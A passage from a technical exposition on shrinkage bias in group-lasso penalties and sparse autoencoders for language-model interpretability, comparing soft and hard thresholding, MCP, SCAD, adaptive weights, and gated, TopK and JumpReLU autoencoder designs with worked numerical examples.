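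which returns lengths of 1.8 and 5.4. The mean squared error falls from 4 to 0.8, but the weak blocks are still 40% too short and the strong ones are now 8% too long. Only a block of original length 4.5 would come back at the right size. No gain can restore both lengths, because thresholding changed their ratio from 5/3 to 3 and a gain leaves that ratio alone.

When an autoencoder holds its decoder rows at unit length, the decoder cannot apply the gain, but the encoder can partly compensate by making u longer before the gate. If the only length is 5, the encoder can output 7, which the gate reduces to 5. If the lengths are 3 and 5, the best single encoder gain is 1.47, and the gate returns 2.41 and 5.35. These are closer to the correct lengths than the decoder gain gets, but both are still wrong. A training penalty on block norms would also discourage the longer codes.

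Features that vary in strength therefore change shape:

- **A disk.** If points fill a disk of radius 5 uniformly, thresholding at 2 sends the inner 16% to the centre and compresses the rest into a disk of radius 3. The best decoder gain is 1.94, which moves the rim out to 5.8 while a point at radius 3 comes back at 1.9. The squared error falls from 29% of the disk's mean squared length to 8%, so a good reconstruction score can hide the distortion.
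- **A segment through the origin.** It stays straight, but each end loses a length of 2, and everything within 2 of the origin collapses to zero.
- **A segment that misses the origin.** The line from (3, −4) to (3, 4) has length 5 at its ends and 3 in the middle. Thresholding moves the ends to (1.8, ±2.4) and the middle to (1, 0), so the straight line becomes a curve. A gain enlarges the curve without straightening it.

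Subtracting the same amount from every radius also exaggerates relative differences in strength. Gupta and colleagues measured a 21 to 27% difference in radius for undecided days. If definite weekdays lay at radius 5, a soft gate with θ = 2 would increase that difference to 35 to 45%, and later rescaling would not change the percentage. Someone reading the latent would therefore overestimate how undecided the model was.

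### Shrinkage measured in sparse autoencoders

Researchers have measured this bias in SAEs with one direction per latent. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with deriving that a feature of true strength g gets the value g − cd/2 when the loss averages the squared error over the d dimensions of the activation and adds an ℓ1 penalty with coefficient c. This shrinkage does not depend on g, as in soft-thresholding. To correct it, the paper fine-tunes the decoder and one scale factor per latent on reconstruction error alone. By itself, a scale factor can fully correct only a latent with one typical strength, because it multiplies all of the latent's values by the same number.

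*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces the relative reconstruction bias, which is the best single number by which to divide all of an SAE's reconstructions. A value below 1 indicates shrinkage. SAEs trained with an ℓ1 penalty on a small language model had values below 1, which fell as the penalty increased. The bias also depends on the data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess model and 0.80 for those trained on an Othello model.

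Individual strengths can be wrong even when the score is 1. In the example with lengths 3 and 5, the thresholded blocks have a score of 1/1.8 = 0.56. Multiplying them by the gain of 1.8 raises the score to exactly 1, but their lengths become 1.8 and 5.4 instead of 3 and 5.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests for shrinkage in individual activations by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then adjusting the active values to minimize the reconstruction error. This adjustment tended to raise the values in ReLU autoencoders trained with an ℓ1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents and need no penalty.

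*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test. In the ℓ1 autoencoder, the adjustment raised active values by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. In the TopK autoencoder, it reduced the error somewhat but left the average value unchanged. The TopK values were therefore neither too low nor too high on average, which suggests that the penalty caused the shrinkage. The same test would work for a subspace latent if the adjustment changed only the length of each active block.

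### From shrinkage to extra decoder directions

Shrinkage also affects which dictionary the SAE learns. The part of a feature that thresholding removes stays in the residual, where another decoder direction can fit it. Dalili and Mahdavi use this to explain feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one feature over many latents.

They consider a single feature whose values are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension b ≥ 2. The dictionary starts with b orthonormal rows that span the subspace, so it can already reconstruct every value exactly. For each value, they choose the coefficients that minimize the squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty,

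½‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

and they call the average of this minimum the risk of the dictionary. The best coefficients are the scalar soft-thresholds. Where all of them survive, each leaves a residual of λ or −λ along its row, and the whole residual has length λ√b.

Now add a unit vector from the same subspace, with coordinates c = (c₁, …, c_b) in the original basis. Its coefficient can stay at zero only if its correlation with the residual is at most λ in absolute value. If the signs of the feature's coordinates match those of c, the correlation is

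λ(|c₁| + … + |c_b|) = λ‖c‖₁.

A unit vector has ‖c‖₁ > 1 unless it lies along one of the axes. Theorem 2 of Dalili and Mahdavi therefore states that when 0 < λ < t/√b, every new direction in the subspace violates the zero condition on a set of feature values with positive probability. Proposition 2 turns the violation into a lower bound on the fall in risk,

½λ²(‖c‖₁ − 1)² · P,

where P is the probability that all the original coefficients survive and their signs match c.

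For u = (3, 4) and λ = 2, the coefficients are (1, 2), the residual is (2, 2) and the loss is 4 + 6 = 10. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) has correlation 2.83 with the residual. Giving it a coefficient of 0.83 and leaving the others unchanged lowers the loss by 0.34. On a circle of radius 5, the region in Proposition 2 covers 11.9% of the points, so the guaranteed fall in average loss is about 0.04.

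That bound is conservative because it keeps the old coefficients fixed. If we optimize all three coefficients, the original two become zero and the diagonal latent alone represents the point, with a coefficient of 2.95. The loss drops to 8.15. The new latent replaces the original two on its part of the circle, which is the simplest form of feature splitting.

Adding more directions leads back to the group lasso. If the dictionary contains every unit vector in the plane, the penalty for producing a vector is smallest when only the latent that points along it is used, and it equals λ times the vector's length. The ℓ1 penalty is then the same as the Euclidean penalty, and the best reconstruction is the block soft-threshold with θ = λ. For u = (3, 4) this gives (1.8, 2.4) and a loss of 8. A single block gives the same result with two rows instead of infinitely many latents.

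Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed width that contains the basis and some duplicate rows. Rotating one duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle towards the sum of the basis vectors lowers the risk, so such a dictionary is not a local minimum. These results assume an ℓ1 penalty and the best possible coefficients for every input. They show which dictionaries have lower risk, but a trained encoder may learn different ones. The results do not cover TopK selection.

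### The same test for a block penalty

Dalili and Mahdavi do not apply this test to the group lasso penalty, but the derivation is short. Let one block with orthonormal rows span the feature's subspace, and let its threshold be θ. If ‖u‖ > θ, the block soft-threshold leaves the residual

r = θu/‖u‖,

which has length θ. If ‖u‖ ≤ θ, the residual is u itself, so its length is again at most θ.

Suppose we add another block D′ with orthonormal rows and the same threshold θ. The new block can stay at zero if ‖rD′ᵀ‖ ≤ θ, where r is the residual from block thresholding. Since D′ has orthonormal rows, multiplying by D′ᵀ never lengthens a vector, so ‖rD′ᵀ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ θ for every feature value and every choice of D′. Because the problem is convex, the old solution remains optimal after the block is added. Scalar thresholding, by contrast, leaves a residual long enough to activate a new direction.

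However, the penalty does not prevent splitting. If D′ spans the same plane, two blocks that each contribute (0.9, 1.2) have the same loss as one block that contributes (1.8, 2.4). The penalty is 2 · 1.5 + 2 · 1.5 = 6 for the two blocks and 2 · 3 = 6 for the single block. Which solution the model learns must therefore depend on something else, such as the encoder or another term in the training loss.

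The result also depends on equal thresholds. With the weight √p_g, a smaller block has a lower threshold and can gain. Suppose that the original block has b rows and the new one has b′ < b rows inside the same subspace. If φ is the angle between u and the new block's span, and ‖u‖ > θ, the new block becomes active when

λ√b · cos φ > λ√b′, or cos²φ > b′/b.

The average of cos²φ over all directions in the subspace is exactly b′/b, so cos²φ often exceeds this ratio. Adding a single direction to a plane lowers the loss for half of the directions in the plane. With λ = √2, the threshold is 2 for the plane and 1.41 for the single direction. If the new direction points along u = (3, 4), it represents the point without the plane, and the loss falls from 8 to 6.07.

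Giving all block sizes the same threshold removes this incentive to split blocks but creates an incentive to merge them. Suppose that two features in perpendicular planes are active together with lengths 3 and 4. The penalty is θ(3 + 4) = 7θ for two separate blocks but only 5θ for one four-dimensional block, because the combined vector has length 5. With the weight √p_g, the penalty is 7√2 · λ ≈ 9.9λ for the separate blocks and 2 · 5λ = 10λ for the combined block, so merging no longer helps. If all blocks have the same size and threshold, using an extra block for a single feature still doesn't lower the penalty, but a block with spare coordinates can lower it by also representing a second feature that is often active at the same time.

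## Ways to select blocks without shrinking them

The block soft-threshold uses one number, θ, both as the length a block must exceed to be kept and as the amount by which it shortens every block it keeps. Statisticians have separated these two roles in several ways: by penalizing the number of active blocks instead of their lengths, by using penalties that level off as blocks get longer, and by fitting the model twice. Developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) arrived at similar solutions in 2024.

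### Counting blocks instead of adding up lengths

Suppose each active block costs a fixed amount λ, whatever its length. With orthonormal rows, the problem for one block is

minimize ½‖z − u‖² + λ · 1[z ≠ 0],

where 1[z ≠ 0] is 1 if any coefficient of the block is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Only two candidates matter. The choice z = 0 costs ½‖u‖². Every nonzero z pays the same λ, so the best one has no misfit, which means z = u at a cost of λ. The block therefore survives when

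‖u‖² > 2λ,

and it keeps its least-squares value. This is the block hard threshold with cutoff √(2λ). For λ = 2 the cutoff is 2. Keeping u = (3, 4) costs 2 and dropping it costs 12.5, so the block stays at (3, 4). Keeping (0.6, 0.8) also costs 2, but dropping it costs only 0.5, so it becomes zero.

Here λ has the units of a squared length, so if all the data double in size, λ must quadruple to select the same blocks. In the group lasso, it must only double. When blocks differ in size, a penalty of λp_g for each selected block g selects those with ‖u_g‖²/p_g > 2λ. This ranks blocks in the same order as the group lasso with Yuan and Lin's weights √p_g.

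Instead of setting a price, we can set the number of active blocks. Top-k block selection solves

minimize ‖z − u‖² with at most k active blocks.

For any set of active blocks, the z closest to u equals u on those blocks and is zero elsewhere. The squared error is then the sum of ‖u_g‖² over the blocks left out, which is smallest when the k blocks with the largest norms are kept. Top-k selection therefore projects u onto the set of codes with at most k active blocks. *A new and improved quantitative recovery analysis for iterative hard thresholding algorithms* (2013) uses the same fact for single coefficients.

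For a single input, top-k selection gives the same result as a hard threshold between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest block norms, so the cutoff changes from input to input. With k = 1, a block with norm 3 is kept if the other block has norm 2, but not if it has norm 4.

### Searching for blocks in a general dictionary

When rows from different blocks are not perpendicular, the value of one block depends on which others are active, so an exact solution may require searching over sets of blocks. *Structured Sparse Regression via Greedy Hard-Thresholding* (Jain, Rao and Dhillon, 2016) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

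Groups that share coefficients add a second difficulty, because the projection can no longer just keep the k groups with the largest norms, as it does when groups are separate. Baldassarre, Bhan and colleagues (2013) prove in *Group-Sparse Model Selection* that choosing the best groups is then equivalent to weighted maximum coverage, the NP-hard problem of picking a fixed number of sets to cover elements with the greatest total weight.

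Block orthogonal matching pursuit avoids the full search by adding one block at a time. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, describe these steps:

1. Start with the residual r = x.
2. Add the block with the largest correlation ‖rD_gᵀ‖.
3. Refit all the chosen blocks by least squares, and recompute r.
4. Repeat until k blocks are active.

In the earlier two-block example, x = (3, 4, 0, 0) lies in the plane of block 1, and one row of block 2 overlaps with that plane. The correlations with the two blocks are 5 and 1.8, so the algorithm picks block 1 and fits its coefficients as (3, 4), leaving no residual. The group lasso with θ = 1 also selects only block 1, but its coefficients have length 4 instead of 5.

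Eldar and colleagues prove when this greedy choice must succeed. Let ρ be the largest singular value of D_gD_hᵀ over all pairs of different blocks, which is the cosine of the smallest angle between two of their subspaces. For blocks of equal size with orthonormal rows, their condition simplifies to

k < ½(1 + 1/ρ).

In the example ρ = 0.6, so the right side is 1.33 and the condition holds for one active block. The condition for single coefficients has the same right side, but its k counts coefficients and the signal has two, so only the block condition gives a guarantee here.

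The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. Eldar and colleagues also show that ρ is at least √(b/d) for a dictionary made of two orthonormal bases of a d-dimensional space. With d = 4,096 and blocks of two, this is 0.022, so the condition covers at most 23 active blocks. An SAE dictionary has many more rows and usually more overlap. The algorithm may still succeed when the condition fails. The condition also guarantees recovery when we minimize the sum of block lengths subject to an exact fit, so it is no reason to prefer the greedy method.

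Iterative hard thresholding instead updates all the blocks together. It takes a gradient step on the misfit, as proximal gradient descent does, and then keeps only the k longest blocks, without shrinking them. In the example with k = 1 and step size 0.625, the length of block 1 is 3.13, 4.30, 4.74 and 4.90 after the first four steps and approaches 5. Jain and colleagues also describe a version that refits the selected blocks after every step, which reaches (3, 4) in the first step.

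Their theory allows predictors with very high correlations, but the guarantee requires the algorithm to keep more blocks than the true model has. The factor grows at least as fast as κ², where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix. In their experiments on poorly conditioned data, iterative hard thresholding was about ten times faster than other greedy methods and convex ones.

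### Penalties that level off

The group lasso penalty grows in proportion to a block's norm, while a count penalty is the same for every nonzero block. Breheny and Huang (2012), in *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models with grouped predictors*, fit models with two penalties that lie between these. Both behave like the group lasso for blocks with norms near zero and level off for blocks with large norms.

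The first is the minimax concave penalty (MCP). As a block's length h grows, the slope of the penalty falls steadily from λ to zero, which it reaches at h = γλ. The parameter γ > 1 controls how quickly this happens. (It is unrelated to the mixing parameter of the sparse-group lasso.) The penalty itself is

λh − h²/(2γ) for h ≤ γλ, and ½γλ² for larger h.

It depends only on length, so the solution keeps the direction of u. On the sloping part, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives h − ‖u‖ + λ − h/γ = 0. The block is zero for ‖u‖ ≤ λ, and otherwise its length is

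h = (‖u‖ − λ) · γ/(γ − 1) for ‖u‖ ≤ γλ, and h = ‖u‖ for ‖u‖ > γλ.

With λ = 2 and γ = 3, group MCP shrinks a block of length 5 to 3 · 1.5 = 4.5 and leaves blocks longer than 6 unchanged. Huang and colleagues point out that group MCP approaches the block soft threshold as γ grows without limit and the block hard threshold as γ approaches 1.

The second is the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD), which needs γ > 2. Its slope is λ until h = λ and then decreases, reaching zero at h = γλ. Group SCAD therefore matches the block soft-threshold up to ‖u‖ = 2λ and leaves the block's length unchanged only beyond γλ. With λ = 2 and γ = 4, it shrinks a block of length 5 to length 3.5.

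For lengths between λ and γλ, group MCP multiplies the soft-thresholded length by a constant. Lengths of 3 and 5 become 1.5 and 4.5, which have the same ratio as the soft-thresholded lengths 1 and 3. Group MCP therefore exaggerates differences in strength, such as the shorter radius of undecided weekdays, as much as the soft threshold does. To preserve these differences, γλ has to be below the shortest length that matters.

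Breheny and Huang compared the penalties in simulations with 100 observations and 100 blocks of four coefficients. Only five blocks were relevant. They chose λ by cross-validation. When the true coefficients were small, all three methods had similar errors. As the coefficients grew, the errors of group MCP and group SCAD approached the theoretical optimum, while the group lasso did increasingly badly and selected far too many blocks. This is consistent with what Huang and colleagues suspected, that the group lasso adds irrelevant blocks to compensate for shrinkage. Group MCP and group SCAD were almost equally accurate, but group MCP selected fewer blocks.

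These penalties can create local minima. With group MCP, the objective is still convex if the smallest eigenvalue of DDᵀ is at least 1/γ, because the curvature of the misfit then outweighs the penalty's downward curvature. The slope of SCAD falls faster, so group SCAD needs the smallest eigenvalue to be at least 1/(γ − 1). In the two-block example this eigenvalue is 0.4, so the objective is convex with γ = 3 for group MCP and γ = 4 for group SCAD. A dictionary with more rows than dimensions has a smallest eigenvalue of zero, so no γ meets either condition. Breheny and Huang's algorithm updates one block at a time and never increases the objective, but it may stop at a local minimum. With 5,000 observations and 100 blocks of ten, a full path of 100 values of λ took 11 seconds for either penalty and 18 for the group lasso.

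### Weights from a first fit

The adaptive group lasso keeps a convex penalty but gives long blocks smaller thresholds. Wang and Leng (2008), in *A note on adaptive group lasso*, first fit the model by least squares, and then solve a group lasso in which block g has the threshold

θ_g = λ/‖ũ_g‖^ν,

where ũ_g is its value in the first fit and ν is a positive exponent. They use ν = 1 in their experiments.

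With orthonormal rows, the first fit in the adaptive group lasso is u itself. For ν = 1, the method therefore shortens a block of length ‖u‖ by λ/‖u‖ and keeps it if ‖u‖² > λ. A cutoff of 2 requires λ = 4, which shortens a block of length 5 by 4/5, to 4.2. This is the James–Stein type of rule with q = 2. In general, the adaptive group lasso with exponent ν is the formula of Haltmeier and colleagues with a = 1 + ν.

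Wang and Leng prove that, with a suitable λ, the method finds the right blocks with probability approaching 1 as the number of observations n grows. Its estimates are then as precise as if the analyst had known the right blocks, which is called the oracle property. The proof requires thresholds that shrink faster than 1/√n for relevant blocks and more slowly than 1/√n for irrelevant ones, so a common threshold won't work. The adaptive weights meet both conditions by raising the thresholds of irrelevant blocks relative to the others, since the least-squares length of an irrelevant block falls like 1/√n.

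In simulations based on Yuan and Lin's, the adaptive group lasso had the lowest error and most often found the true model in almost every setting. On a real data set, it selected fewer factors than the group lasso but was not measurably more accurate. Wang and Leng used six factors to predict teaching evaluations for 340 courses at Peking University. Over 100 random splits, with one standard criterion for choosing λ, the group lasso kept 5.9 factors on average and the adaptive version kept 4.5. Their prediction errors were 0.193 and 0.192, with standard errors of about 0.004.

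When there are more coefficients than observations, the least-squares first fit has no unique solution. *Consistent group selection* (Wei and Huang, 2010) starts from an ordinary group lasso instead, so the whole procedure takes about twice the computation of a single group lasso. A block that the first stage sets to zero gets an infinite threshold, so the second stage cannot recover it. The first stage also shrinks the blocks it keeps, which raises their thresholds in the second stage. If the first stage uses a threshold of 2, a block of length 5 enters the weights with length 3. With λ = 4, the second stage then returns a length of 5 − 4/3 = 3.67, instead of the 4.2 it would return if the weights used the unshrunk length.

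### Refitting the selected blocks

Another option is to use the group lasso only to choose the blocks, then refit those blocks without a penalty. With orthonormal rows, the refit restores each selected block to u, so soft-thresholding followed by a refit is exactly hard thresholding. In the two-block example, the refit lengthens block 1 from 4 to 5. Since λ no longer affects the final lengths of the selected blocks, the analyst can also raise it to remove more irrelevant blocks.

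A full refit can bring back noise. Deledalle, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) study this problem for image restoration in *Block based refitting in ℓ12 sparse regularisation*. Each block holds the horizontal and vertical change in brightness at one pixel, and the penalty is the sum of the blocks' lengths. Most blocks become zero, which gives an image of flat regions, but shrinkage reduces the contrast between them. A plain least-squares refit works well for single coefficients, but for blocks of two or more they report an excessive increase in variance, because the active blocks also cover wide areas of gradual change, where the refit restores noise.

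Their remedy is to let a block's length change freely but discourage changes of direction. If ẑ is the shrunken block and z its refitted value, the refit adds the penalty

λ‖z‖ · (1 − cos(z, ẑ)),

where cos(z, ẑ) is the cosine of the angle between them. For λ = 2 and ẑ = (1.8, 2.4), the refitted value (3, 4) costs nothing, (4, 3) costs 0.4 and (−3, −4) costs 20. Multiplying out the formula shows why it removes the bias. It is the group lasso penalty λ‖z‖ minus its own linear approximation at ẑ, so along the direction of ẑ nothing pulls the block towards zero any more.

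Deledalle and colleagues compare this penalty with five alternatives, including one that forbids any change of direction. Only theirs meets all four of their criteria, such as continuity and a value that increases with the angle. The penalty also performed well in the image experiments, which are more independent evidence because they chose the criteria themselves.

With orthonormal rows the additional penalty has no effect, because u already points along ẑ. It could matter for subspace latents, whose decoder rows overlap across blocks. The strictest version fixes every direction and refits only one length per active block. For 20 active blocks of four coefficients, that leaves 20 unknowns instead of 80, so the refit fits less noise. But it also keeps any error the first fit made in the directions.

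### What each rule costs

The table compares the lengths that the rules return with orthonormal rows and a cutoff of 2. All of them preserve direction.

| Rule | Length 2.1 | Length 3 | Length 5 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block soft-threshold | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Group SCAD, γ = 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Adaptive group lasso, ν = 1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| Group MCP, γ = 3 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
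| Block hard threshold, or full refit | 2.1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

A continuous rule must either keep shrinking long blocks or amplify noise in the lengths of some blocks. At the cutoff, its output is 2 below its input. To make up this difference at greater lengths, the output must grow faster than the input over some range, and there the rule also amplifies noise. Group MCP with γ = 3 grows 1.5 times as fast as its input between lengths 2 and 6, and group SCAD with γ = 4 does the same between 4 and 8. The adaptive group lasso grows twice as fast just above the cutoff, then gradually slows down. The hard threshold is not continuous, and it makes up the whole difference by jumping from 0 to 2 at the cutoff.

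If noise makes a block's length vary between 1.9 and 2.3, the output varies from 0 to 0.3 with the soft threshold, 0 to 0.45 with group MCP, 0 to 0.56 with the adaptive group lasso, and 0 to 2.3 with the hard threshold. The hard threshold is therefore the least stable near the cutoff, though it is the most accurate far above it.

Hard thresholding preserves the shape of a feature clearly better than soft thresholding does. Soft thresholding bends the segment from (3, −4) to (3, 4) into a curve, but hard thresholding leaves it unchanged because all its points are at least 3 from the origin. In a disk of radius 5, hard thresholding moves the inner 16% to the centre and leaves the rest in place. This produces a ring whose sharp inner edge is an artifact of the cutoff.

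### Feature suppression in ordinary autoencoders

Researchers training SAEs first encountered shrinkage as a reconstruction problem. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) cites an example from Cunningham and colleagues, who replaced the layer 2 activations of the small language model Pythia-70m with an SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. This rise includes the effects of every kind of reconstruction error. Wright and Sharkey use the term feature suppression for the part of the error that comes from activations that are too small, and they propose fine-tuning the SAE after training to correct them.

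Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the 2024 paper that introduced the relative reconstruction bias, moved the correction into training. They observe that an SAE's encoder has to detect which features are present and also estimate their sizes, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated SAE computes two values for each latent:

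- **The gate value** determines whether the latent is active. The ℓ1 penalty applies to its positive part.
- **The magnitude** is the latent's output if the gate value is positive. The penalty does not apply to it.

Converting a gate value to on or off provides no useful gradient, so the training loss has an extra term that penalizes the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from the gate values. This increases the compute for each training step by about 50%.

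The gated SAE applies the refitting idea in a single forward pass. The penalized gate values choose the latents, and the reconstruction error alone determines their sizes. Unlike a refit, which solves a new least-squares problem for every x, the gated SAE learns one fixed formula for all inputs.

The gate value and the magnitude share a direction and differ only in scale and offset. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this makes the gated encoder equivalent to a linear encoder followed by the JumpReLU function, which returns v if v is above a threshold and zero otherwise. For example, suppose the gate value is v − 2 and the magnitude is v. At v = 5, the gate value is 3, which is what soft-thresholding would output, but the latent outputs 5. The separate magnitude therefore turns a penalized encoder into a hard threshold, just as a refit turns soft-thresholding into hard thresholding.

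In measurements on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, gated SAEs had a relative reconstruction bias close to 1, so unlike standard SAEs, they had no overall shrinkage. At typical settings, they also needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. In a blinded comparison, human raters found the latents of the two types about equally interpretable.

Removing the shrinkage explains only a small part of this improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a standard SAE trained on the one-layer model, then learned a new scale and offset for the size of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the performance gap to gated SAEs. The ℓ1 penalty had therefore also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which can't be fixed by adjusting the latents' sizes afterwards.

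A second test suggests that many of the worse directions were in the encoder. The test replaced the encoders with a greedy algorithm, a fast variant of orthogonal matching pursuit, that found the active latents from the decoder alone. The best gated decoder was then only marginally better than the best standard one.

### TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

TopK autoencoders use top-k block selection with blocks of one coefficient. This is consistent with the refinement tests described earlier, which found no shrinkage on average in these autoencoders. Some subspace autoencoders apply the same selection to block norms.

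JumpReLU autoencoders use a hard threshold and learn a separate cutoff for each latent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a suite of them on the Qwen3 language models. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active latents, which is the counting penalty applied to single coefficients. Unlike a TopK autoencoder, a JumpReLU autoencoder can use more latents for some tokens than for others.

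A small change in a cutoff usually changes neither the number of active latents nor the reconstruction, so the ordinary gradient with respect to the cutoff is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train it. He et al. use a substitute gradient that responds only to values within a narrow band around the cutoff. The band's width is an extra setting that affects how well the cutoffs train. He et al. report how much of the activations' variance the SAEs explain and how much the language model's loss rises when it runs on the reconstructions. Both measures include shrinkage along with every other error, so they can't show by themselves that shrinkage is gone.

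A hard threshold in the forward pass doesn't prevent shrinkage if the training loss still penalizes the size of the output. Suppose a feature always has strength 5 when present, and the loss for output z is ½(z − 5)² + 2z. The minimum is at z = 3, so the encoder can learn to output 3 whether or not a hard threshold follows it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the related point that parallel work by Taggart used a JumpReLU but did not address the problems of the ℓ1 penalty. We therefore need to know both a design's gate and its training penalty to predict whether it shrinks features.

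Correct sizes don't guarantee correct directions either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Feature splitting can also persist without shrinkage. Suppose again that u = (3, 4), and that the loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of λ = 2 per active latent. Two latents along the axes reconstruct u exactly, for a loss of 4. A single latent along the diagonal leaves a squared error of 0.5, for a loss of 0.25 + 2 = 2.25. Adding the diagonal direction to the dictionary therefore lowers the loss, as it did under the ℓ1 penalty, even though neither solution has any shrinkage.

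He and colleagues found that, for attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with about 16,000 at the same number of active latents. They suggest that more splitting in the larger dictionary may be the cause, but they did not test this. With a subspace latent, if activating a whole plane adds a penalty of 2, one block can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly at that penalty, and adding more directions cannot lower it.

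## Autoencoders trained with a group penalty but no block gate

The simplest way to bring the group lasso into a sparse autoencoder is to change only the training loss. The encoder still computes z = ReLU(xW), one latent at a time, but the sum of block norms replaces the ℓ1 penalty, so training minimizes

‖x − zD‖² + λ(‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖).

### What the penalty changes

The ℓ1 penalty pushes every active latent down with the same force, λ. The gradient of λ‖z_g‖ with respect to a latent z_i in block g is instead

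λ · z_i/‖z_g‖,

so the push on each latent is proportional to its share of the block norm. For z_g = (3, 4) the two pushes are 0.6λ and 0.8λ, and for (0.5, 4) they are 0.12λ and 0.99λ. A latent that is active alone in its block gets the full λ. Weak latents next to strong ones therefore add little to the loss, which favours putting latents that are often active together in the same block. As a vector, the pushes on an active block always have length λ. This is the same constant pull that shortens blocks in the group lasso, so the shrinkage bias remains.

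Without a block gate, ReLU sets each latent to zero when its own input is negative, regardless of the other latents in the block. Inputs of (3, −1) give (3, 0), and inputs of (0.1, −1) give (0.1, 0), which leaves the block active with a norm of only 0.1. A block is off only when all its latents are off. If each latent in a block of four is off for 90% of the data, independently of the others, the whole block is off for only 66%. Training can make the latents switch off together by giving them similar encoder weights, but similar latents are of little use for representing a plane.

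### Engels's test on synthetic circles

Soon after *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* came out, its first author, Josh Engels, tried this design with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. He described the work in a post, *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, which LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* index page lists under 6 May 2025.

The first test used artificial data built from 1,600 known features, each approximately a circle in a 200-dimensional space. They were ellipses rather than exact circles because the two random vectors that defined each one were not exactly perpendicular. Each circle had a 1% chance of being present in a data point, so 16 were present on average. The data point was the sum of one random point from each circle present.

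Two ordinary SAEs, with 8 and 16 latents per circle, provided the baseline. Their decoder rows lay almost entirely in the planes of the circles, but they recovered only about half the variance. The larger SAE put about twice as many rows in each plane as the smaller one, which is feature splitting. Engels counts four rows as the minimum for a circle, one for each direction along two axes, because latents cannot be negative. (Three rows spaced 120 degrees apart would also reach every point.)

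The team then trained group SAEs with two latents per group. The two latents in each group lay in the same circle's plane, but they learned the same direction, and several groups shared each plane. This was the same splitting as before, with every latent duplicated. To separate the copies, the team added a loss term that penalized positive dot products between the vectors in a group. This made the vectors perpendicular, but each circle was still split across several groups, and the team never solved that problem.

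### Why the latents in a group became copies

Engels notes that copying a vector lowers the block norm. A short calculation, which is not in the post, shows by how much. Suppose that a one-dimensional feature of size a points along a unit vector. A single latent represents it with the value a. If all b rows of a block are copies of that vector, each latent needs to supply only a/b, and the block norm is

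√(b · (a/b)²) = a/√b.

For a = 5 and b = 2, the latents are (2.5, 2.5) and the block norm is 3.54. The ℓ1 norm is 5 with or without the copy, so duplication does not lower the penalty in an ordinary SAE. Unit-length rows do not prevent the reduction in the block norm, because b copies act like one row of length √b.

The same holds for any rows of fixed length. Let s₁ be the largest singular value of D_g, which is the greatest factor by which the decoder can lengthen a code. A contribution of length a then needs a code of norm at least a/s₁. The squared singular values add up to the same total as the squared row lengths, which is b for unit rows. So s₁ can be as large as √b, but only if all the rows lie along one line. The penalty therefore favours blocks concentrated on a single direction. Orthonormal rows remove this preference, because every singular value is then 1 and the block norm equals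 the length of the contribution.

On a circle, this loophole leads to splitting. A pair of copies behaves like one ordinary latent with a penalty of λ/√2, so near its own direction it gives a lower loss than an orthonormal block, as a single direction did under the weight √p_g. To get this lower loss all around the circle, the dictionary needs many such pairs, each covering a short arc. The earlier result that a second block cannot lower the loss assumed orthonormal rows, so it doesn't apply here.

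Penalizing only positive dot products is enough to make the rows perpendicular. To produce a vector of length a halfway between two unit rows, the code needs a norm of 0.82a if the rows are 60 degrees apart, a if they are perpendicular and 1.41a if they are 120 degrees apart. The block norm therefore pulls the rows together, and the extra term pushes them apart only until they are perpendicular. Simon and Tibshirani's standardized penalty, ‖z_gD_g‖, would also remove the advantage of duplicate rows, because it equals a for any number of duplicates.

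### Why several groups shared a circle

Engels does not explain the remaining groups, but ReLU accounts for some of them. Because ReLU prevents latents from being negative, two perpendicular latents reach only a quarter of their plane. Covering a circle takes at least two such groups, for example one with rows along the positive axes and one with rows along the negative axes. Even a perfect result would therefore have had two groups per circle.

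With those two groups, representing the point (3, −4) takes 3 from one group and 4 from the other, so the penalty is 7λ instead of 5λ. Averaged over the circle, the penalty is 14% higher than with a single block that allows negative values. Four groups, one for each quadrant, could remove this excess if the encoder used only the right group for each point. A ReLU encoder can only approximate that, because a latent would have to jump from 5 to 0 as the point crossed an axis. Still, the penalty favors using more than two groups. Groups beyond the fourth neither lower nor raise the penalty, so the loss does not favor merging them.

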